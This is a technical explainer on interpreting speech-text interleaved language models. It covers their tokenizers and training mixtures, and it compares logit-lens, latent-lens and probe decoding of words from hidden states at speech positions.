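# Interpreting language models that interleave text and speech tokens

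## How text and speech tokens come to share one sequence

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a sequence, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A speech language model does the same for speech, and in many designs for text as well. The older way to build a voice assistant is to chain three systems. A recogniser transcribes the user, a text model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. In *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) identify three problems with this chain. The transcript loses pitch and tone of voice, every stage adds delay, and mistakes in one stage carry over to the next.

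Several research groups have therefore taken an existing text model and trained it to handle speech in the same sequence as text. This matters for interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent, because findings about text might also hold for speech if one network processes both. Researchers have learned a good deal about how text models store and retrieve facts, but Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* that speech models have been studied much less. Whether the findings about text hold for speech depends in part on how the speech gets into the sequence.

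### From sound to a finite set of codes

Text is already divided into symbols, but audio is a waveform, commonly stored as 16,000 numbers per second. A speech tokenizer converts it into a shorter sequence in two steps. An encoder network turns the waveform into a series of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound. A quantizer then replaces each vector with a speech token, which is the number of the closest entry in a fixed list. Each token represents 40 milliseconds of audio in SpiritLM, a model from Meta AI, and 80 milliseconds in GLM-4-Voice, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

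SpiritLM takes its encoder from HuBERT, a network that learns from recordings without transcripts. So does SpeechGPT, a model from Fudan University that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechGPT*, describe. During HuBERT's training the network receives audio with some stretches masked out and has to predict a label for each masked stretch. The labels come from k-means clustering, a procedure that sorts vectors into K groups by assigning each vector to the nearest group centre, moving every centre to the average of its members, and repeating. Once the centres are fixed, tokenizing new audio is a matter of looking up the nearest one. If v is the vector for one stretch of sound and c₀ to c₍K−1₎ are the centres, the token is

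u = the k for which ‖v − c_k‖ is smallest.

Both models then delete repeats, so that three consecutive tokens with the code 34 become one. The number of tokens no longer gives the duration of a sound, so SpiritLM needs a separate component to predict durations when it turns codes back into audio. Even without repeats, speech takes many more tokens than text. *SPIRIT LM* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024) shows a recording of the word "stop" that takes 17 codes. The paper calls the codes phonetic because they capture the sounds of speech better than its meaning. A second version, SpiritLM Expressive, adds codes for pitch and speaking style and sorts all the codes by time into one stream.

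GLM-4-Voice gets its speech tokens from a modified speech recogniser. In *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) insert two layers in the middle of the encoder of whisper-large-v3. A pooling layer averages neighbouring vectors, reducing their rate from 50 a second to 12.5. A vector quantization layer replaces each averaged vector with the nearest of 16,384 codebook vectors, whose index becomes the speech token. The researchers fine-tune the recogniser with this bottleneck in place, so the later layers have to produce the transcript from the speech tokens alone. During training, the codebook vectors follow a running average of the encoder's output, and vectors that fall out of use are reset to new positions.

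On the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the recogniser got 1.85% of words wrong at 50 tokens a second and still only 2.10% at 12.5. Zeng and colleagues also tried 6.25 tokens a second. The recogniser still worked well at that rate, but when they turned the tokens back into audio and transcribed it, the word error rate was 14.41%, up from 8.43% at 12.5 tokens a second.

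The difference between the tokenizers affects how to interpret any later result. HuBERT codes come from a network trained without transcripts. If a researcher can decode a word from SpiritLM's activations at speech positions, the transformer probably did most of the processing that turned sounds into that word. GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer learned its codes on transcription, so they may already carry part of the word before the language model processes them.

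### One vocabulary and one output matrix

All of these models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step transforms the result at each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and interpretability researchers decode, compare and edit these hidden states. The 9-billion-parameter text model underneath GLM-4-Voice has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. A sequence of 100 tokens therefore produces 4,000 hidden states.

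Adding speech to this machinery requires few changes. Zhang and colleagues write SpeechGPT's new vocabulary as a union, V″ = V ∪ V′, where V is the text vocabulary and V′ is the set of K speech codes. They build a larger embedding matrix, copy the trained text vectors into its first |V| rows, and fill the remaining rows with random values. Nguyen and colleagues also start SpiritLM's speech embeddings from random values, so in both models a speech code such as 34 has no learned meaning until the model trains on speech.

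The output side grows in the same way. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state h by an output matrix with one vector w for each vocabulary entry, text and speech alike, and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(next token is i) = exp(w_i · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h).

The sum over j covers the whole joint vocabulary. GLM-4-Voice has 151,552 text entries and 16,384 speech codes, so it computes about 168,000 scores at every position, nine in ten of them for text. Text and speech tokens share one probability distribution at every position, even in the middle of a spoken word, where training makes a text token unlikely but the architecture still allows one. SpiritLM's training data mark each switch between text and speech with a special token, and Modica and colleagues explain that the most recent marker determines whether the model continues in text or in speech.

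The joint output matrix is convenient for interpretability because a researcher can apply it to a hidden state from a speech position and see which text tokens score highest, without training anything new.

### Three formats that share a name

Researchers use "interleaved" for at least three arrangements of text and speech, and what an experiment can show depends on which one the model uses. The examples for all three use the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", with a1, a2 and so on standing for successive speech tokens.

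SpiritLM switches between text and speech at word boundaries. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the words "sat on" take spoken form:

> (text marker) the cat (speech marker) a1 a2 a3 … (text marker) the mat

Each word occurs once, as text or as speech. To predict "the mat", the model has to use "sat on", which appears only as speech. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesised that this requirement would lead the model to align text and speech.

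GLM-4-Voice alternates in its output. As Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, explain, the model writes a block of text tokens, then a block of speech tokens that voice the text, and repeats, with 13 text tokens to 26 speech tokens. The example sentence would fit into a single text block of that size, so the blocks here are shorter:

> the cat sat a1 … a6 on the mat a7 … a12 a13 …

Each word of the answer appears twice in the sequence, first as text and later as speech, and the speech continues after the text has ended. Interleaving the two shortens the user's wait because the model can start speaking before it has finished writing the answer. GLM-4-Voice, for example, can produce its first sound after 13 text tokens and 10 speech tokens.

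SpeechGPT works through a fixed chain. Given a spoken question, the model first transcribes it, then writes an answer, then voices the answer. With q1, q2 and so on for the speech tokens of the question "where did the cat sit":

> q1 q2 q3 … (transcript marker) where did the cat sit (text-answer marker) the cat sat on the mat (spoken-answer marker) a1 a2 a3 …

The question also appears twice here, first as speech and then as text. GLM-4-Voice skips the transcript, so its answer directly follows the spoken question.

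The sequence format affects how a researcher can interpret a word decoded from a hidden state. Suppose the word is "mat", decoded at a speech position. In SpiritLM's format, the word doesn't appear in the preceding text, so the model must have derived it from the speech or guessed it from context. In the spoken answers of GLM-4-Voice and SpeechGPT, the written word appears a few or a few dozen positions earlier, so attention can retrieve it from there. For both of those models, the spoken question is a better place to test whether the model derives words from speech, because no written copy comes before it.

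### How the three models learned

| | SpiritLM Base | GLM-4-Voice | SpeechGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model it starts from | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | GLM-4-9B-Base, 9 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
| Source of speech codes | HuBERT with k-means | Whisper encoder with a codebook | multilingual HuBERT with k-means |
| Speech codes added | 501 | 16,384 | K (no figure given) |
| Training after the text model | one stage of further pre-training | pre-training, then dialogue fine-tuning | speech pre-training, then two rounds of instruction tuning |
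| Mixed spans in pre-training | yes, from recordings | yes, from synthetic codes | no |

Nguyen and colleagues trained SpiritLM on pure text, pure speech and interleaved sequences, drawing a third of each batch from each kind. They built the interleaved sequences from 111,000 hours of transcribed speech in which software had marked when each word was spoken. At each training step they picked new points for switching between text and speech, with text spans of 10 to 30 words and speech spans of 5 to 15. They trained the models they report on about 100 billion tokens. SpiritLM is a base model, so it continues whatever sequence it receives and has not been trained as an assistant.

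Training on sentences that mix speech and text evidently works better than training on whole utterances paired with their transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues trained a comparison model on such pairs, some with the speech first and some with the text first, for the same number of steps as SpiritLM. Given the spoken beginning of a short story and two written endings, SpiritLM picked the right ending 88.6% of the time and the comparison model 71.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

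Transcribed recordings are scarce, however, so Zeng and colleagues use synthetic data. They take ordinary web text and choose random spans, with an average length of ten, until the spans cover 30% of the document. A separate model with 1.5 billion parameters then converts each span directly into speech codes, so no one has to record or synthesise the audio. In one of their samples, about Eugene Van Reed, a nineteenth-century trader from San Francisco, 53 speech codes replace the opening words up to "first traveled to japan in", and the text resumes with "1859".

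Speech needs more tokens than text, so converting 30% of the text makes speech codes about 60% of the tokens in the English data. The method also introduces errors. When the group turned samples of the codes into sound and transcribed them, 11.62% of the English words were wrong, partly because web text contains strings that are hard to pronounce.

GLM-4-Voice uses this recipe for pre-training on a trillion tokens. About 600 billion of them come from interleaved sequences, compared with a third of the training mix for SpiritLM. The rest consists of plain text, 700,000 hours of untranscribed speech, and paired speech and text for recognition and synthesis. The model learns to alternate text and speech in its output only later, during fine-tuning on dialogues. Zeng and colleagues split each dialogue example into two tasks, writing the answer to a spoken question and speaking an answer already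 written. They trained the model for 20 passes over the data on the speech task but only 4 on the text task, because it learned the text task faster. Since GLM-4-Voice was trained on both kinds of interleaving, an experimenter who finds something in the released chat model cannot tell from that model alone which kind produced it.

When trained with the synthetic data, the 9-billion-parameter model gave correct written answers to 64.7% of the spoken questions in a test set called Llama Questions. Without that data, it answered 2.3% correctly, even though it had still trained on plain text, speech and recognition pairs. Zeng and colleagues kept the other data unchanged, so the weaker model also saw far fewer tokens in total, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

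SpeechGPT was trained differently, in three stages, none of which included sentences that switch between text and speech partway through. Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA to continue sequences of speech codes from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. They then tuned it on text instructions and on 9 million pairs of speech and transcript, phrased as instructions to transcribe or read aloud. Finally, they used 37,969 examples to teach it the chain from question to spoken answer, updating only about 6 million added parameters. The SpeechGPT paper describes a 13-billion-parameter model, but the GLM-4-Voice paper lists SpeechGPT at 7 billion in its comparisons, so results reported for "SpeechGPT" may not all come from the same weights.

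These designs date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers have kept training and studying word-level models. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) covers new ones trained on real recordings and synthetic stories, and finds that a mixture of both works better for a range of speakers than either alone.

### Models that take speech in without tokens

Another family of speech models, here called adapter models, has no speech tokens in its input vocabulary. An audio encoder produces continuous vectors, which the language model receives in place of token embeddings. Qwen-Audio connects a text model to the Whisper encoder this way and answers only in text. Llama-Omni and Freeze-Omni add a separate speech generator after the language model, so, as Zeng and colleagues observe in the GLM-4-Voice paper, the language model determines what the voice says but not how it sounds.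 Cui and colleagues note that continuous vectors keep fine detail that quantization often discards. The two families also differ in what they are trained to predict. SpiritLM learns to predict the next speech code at nearly every speech position, so its hidden states there have to support that prediction as well as whatever they represent about words. An adapter model has no speech code to predict at its input positions, so its hidden states there can support the text answer instead. Because of this difference, an interpretability result from one family is at best a hint about the other.

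### What sharing a network leaves open

SpiritLM, GLM-4-Voice and SpeechGPT each process both kinds of token with one set of weights, which comes from a model that had already learned facts and grammar from text. There is some direct evidence that these models use what they learned from text when they process speech. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports implicit transcription, meaning that the written form of a spoken word can appear in hidden states at speech positions, though more clearly in some models than in others. Performance still differs between text and speech. On a harder version of the story test, SpiritLM chose the right ending for 79.4% of stories in text and 61.0% of the same stories in speech. Modica and colleagues ask whether the mechanism for recalling facts is independent of the form of the input. The same question applies to every other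 finding established at text positions, which may or may not hold at speech positions even though one transformer processes both.

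## Decoding words from the hidden states at speech positions

Findings about text can carry over to speech only if the hidden states at speech positions contain something like words. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (June 2026, since revised), Talia Sternberg, Gallil Maimon and Yossi Adi of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem looked for such words. Their main results concern three research models of about 3 billion parameters each. Two belong to SIMS, the family of word-level interleaved models from *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*. SIMS-Llama starts from the text model Llama 3.2 and SIMS-Qwen from Qwen2.5, and both have an interleaved fraction of one third. Sternberg and colleagues trained the third model, Llama-2/3, themselves, also starting from Llama 3.2 but with an interleaved fraction of two thirds.

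As in SpiritLM, the 500 speech tokens come from HuBERT, which learned without transcripts. The model was trained only to predict the next token. The researchers used transcripts with word timings to choose which words to replace with speech, but no training example requires the model to turn a spoken word into its own written form. Inside a spoken word, the correct next token is always another speech token, so a model could do well in training without ever ranking a text token highly there.

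### Three ways to decode a hidden state

The logit lens takes the calculation that a model performs after its last layer and applies it earlier. If h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at speech position i after layer ℓ, the logit lens gives each entry x of the joint vocabulary the probability

p(x | i, ℓ) = softmax( W · Norm( h(i, ℓ) ) )_x.

Norm is the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector, W is the joint output matrix, and softmax converts scores to probabilities. The result is the model's actual prediction at the last layer, and at earlier layers it is the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Computing this at earlier layers is reasonable because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, which makes hidden states from different layers somewhat comparable.

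However, training fits the output matrix only to the last layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how text models choose between writing systems, warns that logit-lens readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers, and it analyzes only the last ten. The logit lens can also miss information in a form the output matrix doesn't pick up. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, found this problem in models that process images. On average across 15 such models, GPT-5 judged the logit lens's descriptions meaningful for 24% of the hidden states at image positions, compared with 68% for their alternative, the latent lens.

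The latent lens compares hidden states with other hidden states from the same model. Sternberg and colleagues adapted it to speech in four steps. They first collected passages of web text containing the words in their test set, along with random other words. They ran each speech model on these passages as ordinary text and recorded the hidden states at each word. For every word w and every layer ℓ, they then averaged the recorded vectors into one reference vector r(w, ℓ). Finally, they scored each hidden state from a speech position against every reference vector by the cosine of the angle between the two:

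score(w | i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) · r(w, ℓ) / ( ‖h(i, ℓ)‖ ‖r(w, ℓ)‖ ).

The words with the highest scores are the decoded candidates.

In the original method, Krojer and colleagues keep a separate vector for each occurrence of a word instead of averaging them, so they can return the whole sentence each vector came from. They also compare hidden states across layers. Hidden states at image positions in the first layers were closest to text hidden states from the middle of the network, often layers 8 to 16. If the same is true of speech, a comparison within one layer will miss some words in the early layers.

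Linear probes need labelled data. For each model and layer, Sternberg and colleagues trained one classifier to predict the current word and another to predict the next word, both of the form

P(word | h) = softmax( A h + b ).

They learned A and b from 5 million speech positions in People's Speech, a corpus of transcribed recordings, and left the speech model unchanged. The probe chooses among the 10,000 most frequent text tokens plus the words in the test set. It can detect a word along any direction in the hidden state, even one the model's output matrix doesn't use. But it also learns from its labels which direction belongs to which word, whereas the logit lens and the latent lens depend on a correspondence already in the model. A high probe score is therefore weaker evidence that the model itself treats the spoken word as text.

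### From speech codes to text tokens and back

Before looking for particular words, Sternberg and colleagues measured how the logit lens divides its probability between the text and speech vocabularies. For a spoken word w that covers the speech positions S(w), they add up the probability of all text tokens at each position and keep the largest sum:

text mass(w, ℓ) = max over i in S(w) of Σ p(x | i, ℓ), with x running over all text tokens.

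The speech mass is the same quantity with x running over the speech tokens. The two maxima may come from different positions, so they can add up to more than 1 for a single word.

With speech input, speech tokens hold most of the probability in layers 0 to 2 of SIMS-Llama. Text tokens dominate from layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens dominate again in layers 26 to 28, just before the model outputs its next speech code. With written input, text tokens dominate in every layer.

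This pattern could arise simply because the text vocabulary is much larger than the set of 500 speech codes. A hidden state that carried no information and spread its probability evenly over all tokens would also put almost all of it on text. Sternberg and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with only the top 200 tokens and found the same three stages, so the shift doesn't come from adding up many thousands of tiny probabilities. Text tokens could still reach the top 200 by chance more often than speech codes, because there are more of them. The case for implicit transcription also depends on recovering the right words, and text mass ignores which text tokens receive the probability. A hidden state that ranks "seven" and "blue" highest during the word "kingdom" counts as much as one that ranks "kingdom" highest.

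### How many words each method recovers

The main test set consists of 282 short prompts with a single correct completion, such as "The capital of France is" or "The opposite of hot is". A speech synthesiser read the prompts aloud, and the Whisper recogniser marked when each word was spoken. Sternberg and colleagues then computed a cumulative Recall@k for each depth L:

Recall@k(L) is the share of words w whose correct token is in the top k for at least one position i in S(w) and at least one layer ℓ ≤ L.

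If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, only the first has to match. For each spoken word, the researchers drew 20 other words of similar frequency in web text as controls and scored them by the same rule.

The table gives Recall@10 over all layers, in percent, with controls in parentheses. The paper shows the logit lens controls only as curves, which lie well below the results for the spoken words.

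| Model and speech | Logit lens, current | Logit lens, next | Latent lens, current | Latent lens, next | Probe, current | Probe, next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS-Llama, synthetic prompts | 61.9 | 23.9 | 68.1 (14.8) | 41.2 (11.3) | 87.7 (9.3) | 30.6 (6.8) |
| SIMS-Llama, natural speech | 71.7 | 27.1 | 40.3 (6.3) | 20.0 (6.4) | 89.4 (8.2) | 57.4 (6.7) |
| Llama-2/3, synthetic prompts | 49.0 | 15.7 | 71.9 (16.0) | 34.0 (12.5) | 81.7 (13.1) | 32.3 (11.4) |
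| Llama-2/3, natural speech | 57.7 | 17.4 | 51.7 (6.8) | 28.2 (6.9) | 87.7 (10.6) | 58.5 (9.9) |
| SIMS-Qwen, synthetic prompts | 32.9 | 6.5 | 58.7 (15.7) | 35.0 (12.5) | 87.1 (3.5) | 31.4 (3.8) |
| SIMS-Qwen, natural speech | 40.8 | 16.5 | 43.6 (5.7) | 28.9 (5.9) | 88.0 (2.9) | 56.7 (2.3) |

All three methods recover the current word far more often than the control words, in every model and on both kinds of speech. However, on the synthetic prompts, the latent lens also recovers about one in seven control words, which have no connection to what the speaker said.

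The methods rank the models differently. The probes recover between 82% and 88% of current words on the synthetic prompts in all three models, while the logit lens ranges from 33% to 62%. SIMS-Qwen's hidden states thus seem to identify the word about as reliably as SIMS-Llama's, but in a form that its output matrix decodes less often. Of the two Llama models, SIMS-Llama scores higher with the logit lens and Llama-2/3 with the latent lens. A logit-lens score partly measures how well a model's hidden states align with its output matrix, so this alignment may account for some of the differences between models in Sternberg and colleagues' sweep over training mixtures, which also uses the logit lens.

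The natural speech comes from seven corpora. Five of them (People's Speech, LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli, TED-LIUM and the Spoken Wikipedia Corpus) also supplied training speech for the models, so good results on them could reflect familiar material. The other two, VCTK and the spoken photo captions of Flickr8k, are not listed as training data. In SIMS-Llama, the latent lens recovers 76.3% of current words from VCTK and 68.3% from Flickr8k, more than from any of the five training corpora, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the main result.

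The latent lens does worst on VoxPopuli (26.3%) and the Spoken Wikipedia Corpus (24.5%). These two seem to weigh heavily in the total of 40.3%, because a simple average over the seven corpora would be 52%. The logit lens recovers more words from natural speech than from the synthetic prompts, so the latent lens's drop may come from its averaged reference vectors, which could fit the words of parliamentary speeches and encyclopedia articles less well.

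The probe's results vary much less for the current word than for the next word. For the current word, they range from 82.1% to 97.4% in SIMS-Llama. For the next word, the probe reaches 70.9% on People's Speech, the corpus it was trained on, and between 39.4% and 57.6% on the other six. It probably predicts words in natural speech at least partly because it learned phrases typical of People's Speech.

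### What stricter rules leave

Recall@10 is a generous measure because it counts a word as decoded if the correct token is among the top ten candidates from any of the word's hidden states. A word that covers eight speech positions in SIMS-Llama has 8 × 29 = 232 hidden states, counting the embeddings as layer 0.

Sternberg and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which positions count. In SIMS-Llama, the logit lens recovers 61.7% of words if any position counts, 33.9% if only the word's last position counts, and 9.2% if only its first position counts. The paper's main results give a slightly different any-position figure, 61.9%.

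A low score at the first position is expected, because the model has received only the word's first speech code, and correct guesses there may depend as much on the preceding sentence as on the sound. The low score at the last position is more surprising, because the model has received the whole word by then, yet the correct token is among the top ten for only a third of all words. For another 28%, it is in the top ten at an earlier position but not at the last. Errors in the word timings could explain some of these cases, and in others the hidden state may already have more to do with what comes next. The word can typically be decoded at only a few of its positions, and these differ from word to word. Anyone trying to edit or steer the representation of a spoken word would therefore often miss it by always choosing the last position, as one might in text.

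The share of words recovered also depends on how many top candidates are counted. In SIMS-Llama, the correct token ranks first somewhere for 37.2% of words, in the top five for 55.2%, and in the top thirty for 73.8%. In Llama-2/3, it ranks first for 27.3% and in the top thirty for 65.0%. In both models, the correct token ranks first at some point for more than half of the words recovered under the top-ten rule.

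Summaries of the paper still repeat a number from the abstract of its first version, which reported that the transcription was among the top candidates for as much as 77% of the data but didn't give the length of the candidate list. SIMS-Llama reaches only 73.8% even with thirty candidates, so the 77% presumably refers to a longer list or a different model. The revised version omits that number and reports about 62% for SIMS-Llama with ten candidates. It also replaces the random-word comparison, which scored about zero, with the more demanding frequency-matched control.

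A cumulative measure can only rise with depth, so it cannot show where the signal ends. Recall computed separately for each layer is highest in the middle layers and falls toward the output with all three methods, which is consistent with the speech tokens returning in layers 26 to 28. Sternberg and colleagues report that a substantial subset of the words recovered at least once stays recoverable over several consecutive layers. This makes isolated chance matches a less likely explanation, but it is not independent confirmation. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a token that ranks highly by chance in one layer may well do so in the next.

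### From "king" to "kingdom"

As SIMS-Llama processes the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens's top text token changes partway through "kingdom". At the word's early speech positions, the model has received only the first sounds, and the top token is "king". As more speech codes arrive, "kingdom" replaces it. At the end of the prompt, "London" becomes decodable, although the word isn't in the prompt. Under the recall rule, "kingdom" counts as recovered if it enters the top ten at any position, and the earlier "king" isn't penalized.

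In this sentence the model could have predicted "kingdom" from "United". Sternberg and colleagues therefore also used recordings of single words, which give the model no context to predict from. For "teacher", the logit lens gives first "tea", then "teach", then "teacher". "White" begins as "why", and "Pakistan" begins as "pack", then becomes "istan", then the full name. The text tokens here follow the sounds as they come in. The recall figures for whole sentences also suggest that sound contributes a lot. The logit lens recovers 61.9% of current words in SIMS-Llama but only 23.9% of next words, for which the model has to rely on context.

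The logit lens never ranks some words first. For "lime", its top candidate is initially "lie" and then "line". The final consonants of "lime" and "line" sound alike, and a tokenizer with only 500 codes may not separate them reliably. If so, the error occurred before the language model received any input, but it could equally have arisen in the transformer. "Lime" may still be among the ten candidates and count as recovered, which is one reason the stricter Recall@1 is informative.

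If later layers rely on the decoded word, a mishearing of this kind would lead the model to process a question about limes partly as a question about lines. The first version of the paper suggested that temporary mismatches such as "why" for "white" may contribute to the difference between a model's text and speech representations, but this remains a conjecture. The examples come from a few individual recordings, and Sternberg and colleagues describe them as exploratory and do not estimate how often mishearings occur.

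### Upcoming words, answers and the question of order

Next words are harder to recover than current ones, partly because there is often no single correct continuation. After "United", both "Kingdom" and "States" are reasonable, but only one is scored as correct. Anticipation also occurs outside the SIMS family. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives similar examples from a model that can listen and speak at once, including "cons" decoded while the user was still saying "and" in "pros and cons".

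The factual prompts allow a cleaner test, because the next word is the answer. At the last word of the prompt, the correct answer is among the top ten candidates for 41.6% of prompts in SIMS-Llama and 24.0% in Llama-2/3. It ranks first for 23.2% and 5.6%, respectively. The top-one scores are probably more meaningful, because some categories are so small that a list of ten could contain every possible answer, as with the seven days of the week. The frequency-matched control doesn't address this, because a word as common as "Monday" is usually not another weekday. The sample may also be smaller than the full 282 prompts, since all the published answer percentages are multiples of 0.8, which would fit 125 scored prompts but not 282. With 125 prompts, a score of about 40% would have a standard error of roughly four percentage points, which is still small compared with the difference between the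 two models.

Sternberg and colleagues found no consistent order across the dataset between transcribing a word and predicting the next one, and they suggest that the two signals may overlap. The first version of their paper described a transcription phase, followed by prediction in text and a return to speech. The revised version no longer claims a fixed sequence.

The choice of method could also affect whether transcription or prediction appears to come first. When Krojer and colleagues gave a vision-language model a picture of written text, the latent lens returned the word in the picture, "couch", and the logit lens returned a likely continuation, "potato". The logit lens favors continuations less on speech, where it recovers current words more often than upcoming ones. Still, an argument about the order would be more convincing if both methods supported it.

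### Whether the model uses the decoded words

Decoding reads the hidden states without changing the model, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the written words. They might be a by-product of starting from a text model, while the next speech code and the spoken answer depend on other information in the same hidden states. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the attention heads or pathways that produce the transcription. They also did not strengthen or weaken the transcription to see whether the model's answers change. Models that transcribe better also show better factual knowledge from speech, but both could result from a common cause, such as longer training.

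Researchers have also decoded hidden states in other designs, for example by applying the logit lens to the adapter models Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and by training output heads for each layer of GLM-4-Voice. These results cover more models but have the same limitation without interventions on the hidden states.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the logit lens on four multilingual text models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin and found English words in the intermediate layers, mostly for nouns and verbs. They also added steering vectors to the hidden states to try to change the topic of the generated sentences. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language, which suggests that the English-like representations affect the output.

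A comparable experiment could give SIMS-Llama the spoken prompt "The capital of France is", replace the part of the hidden states that corresponds to the text token "France" with the part for "Italy", and leave the speech codes unchanged. If the model then gave a higher probability to a spoken "Rome" than to a spoken "Paris", that would mean it uses the decoded word to arrive at its answer.

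## How the share of interleaved training data changes what can be decoded

SIMS-Llama, SIMS-Qwen and Llama-2/3 all started from a text model and trained on interleaved data, so comparing them can't show whether the starting weights or the interleaved data produce implicit transcription. Sternberg and colleagues therefore trained seven versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, changing only the starting weights and the training data. Some versions started with the trained text model's weights, others with random weights. They were trained on speech alone, on speech and text in separate sequences, or on a mix of speech, text and interleaved sequences in which the interleaved share was 1/3, 2/3 or 5/6.

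Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for a total of about 1.3 billion tokens. The table gives logit-lens recall on the synthetic prompts, in percent. A word counts as recalled if the lens decodes it at any of its speech positions, in any layer. For comparison, the table includes SIMS-Llama, which has the same mixture as Llama-1/3 but comes from an earlier training run.

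| Model | Starting weights | Interleaved fraction | Current word, top 1 | Current word, top 10 | Current word, top 30 | Next word, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS-Llama | text model | 1/3 | 37.2 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 23.9 |
| Llama-1/3 | text model | 1/3 | 32.7 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 15.3 |
| Llama-2/3 | text model | 2/3 | 27.3 | 49.1 | 65.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama-5/6 | text model | 5/6 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
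| Llama, speech and text | text model | none | 0.2 | 3.8 | 18.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama, speech only | text model | none | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Random, speech and text | random | none | 0.0 | 5.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| Random-1/3 | random | 1/3 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 5.8 |

The published percentages are all multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 spoken words. If so, the correct token is in the top ten for 312 words in Llama-1/3, 314 in Llama-2/3 and 17 in Llama-5/6.

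### Interleaving and a trained text model

Llama-1/3 and the version trained on separate speech and text have the same starting weights, joint vocabulary and number of training steps. Only Llama-1/3 gets a third of its tokens from sequences that switch between text and speech, and its recall is 48.8%, compared with 3.8% for the other version. Training on both kinds of token in one vocabulary is evidently not enough to make spoken words decodable as text. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because interleaved tokens replace pure speech and pure text when the total is fixed, but it is hard to see how less pure speech could raise recall thirteenfold.

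The 0.2% for the speech-only version, one word out of 640, is weak evidence of what that model represents. Its correct next token was always a speech token, so training pushed down the scores of text tokens. The logit lens uses the same output matrix, so it would show almost no text tokens even if the hidden states still identified the word.

Random-1/3 was trained on the same mixture as Llama-1/3 but without the text model's weights, and its recall is 2.2%. Even this may overstate how much it transcribes, because it recovers the next word more often than the current one, while SIMS-Llama, Llama-1/3 and Llama-2/3 do the reverse. If the hits came from the sound of a word, the current word should be recovered more often. The hits more likely come from very common words such as "the" and "of", which occur in many of the prompts and which a poorly trained model may rank highly everywhere. This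 would also explain why the random model trained on separate speech and text reaches 25.3% with thirty candidates and 0% with one.

Sternberg and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, implicit transcription needs both interleaving and a pretrained text model. But they used only 1.3 billion tokens, which is very little for training a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues trained a randomly initialized version of SpiritLM on 100 billion tokens, about 75 times as many. On the easier story test, with a spoken beginning and written endings, it chose correctly 88.1% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the regular SpiritLM. So with enough data, a model can learn to connect speech and text from interleaving without starting from a text model. The random start did leave it with less knowledge. On MMLU, a written multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects,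 it scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give, while the regular version scored 36.9%. Nobody seems to have decoded hidden states from the randomly initialized SpiritLM, so Random-1/3 might also have developed implicit transcription with much longer training.

Like the decoding results, SpiritLM's benchmark results point to a benefit from interleaving. When both the beginning and the endings of the stories were spoken, the speech-only version of SpiritLM scored 72.9%. Adding text in separate sequences raised the score to 74.0%, and interleaving speech and text raised it to 82.9%. Most of the other published scores for the version with separate sequences are unusable. In 11 of 13 columns, they are identical to those of a model trained on alternating written and spoken copies of each word, probably because of a copying error.

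SpiritLM can also write out transcripts when prompted. Given ten examples of speech followed by its transcript, it transcribed clean LibriSpeech recordings with a word error rate of 21.9%, although its training data contained no transcription task. At least in SpiritLM, then, interleaving creates a correspondence between spoken and written words that is good enough for the model to use when prompted. Adding recognition and synthesis pairs to the training data reduced the error rate to 6.0%.

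### The collapse at five sixths

Llama-5/6 had more interleaved training than any other version, yet its correct tokens almost never reach the top ten and never rank first. Among the top thirty candidates, its recall is 17.0%, close to the 18.9% of the version trained without interleaving.

Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving may shift the training distribution or leave too little pure speech and pure text. The test prompts are pure speech, which a model might process differently if it rarely trained on such sequences. If the remaining data were split evenly between speech and text, pure speech made up a third of the tokens for Llama-1/3, a sixth for Llama-2/3 and a twelfth for Llama-5/6. However, going from a third to a sixth had no effect on top-ten recall, so this explanation requires a sharp threshold below a sixth. One could test it by decoding words from spoken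 spans inside written sentences, since Llama-5/6 trained mostly on such contexts. If the words became decodable there, the unfamiliar format of the test prompts would probably be what hinders decoding.

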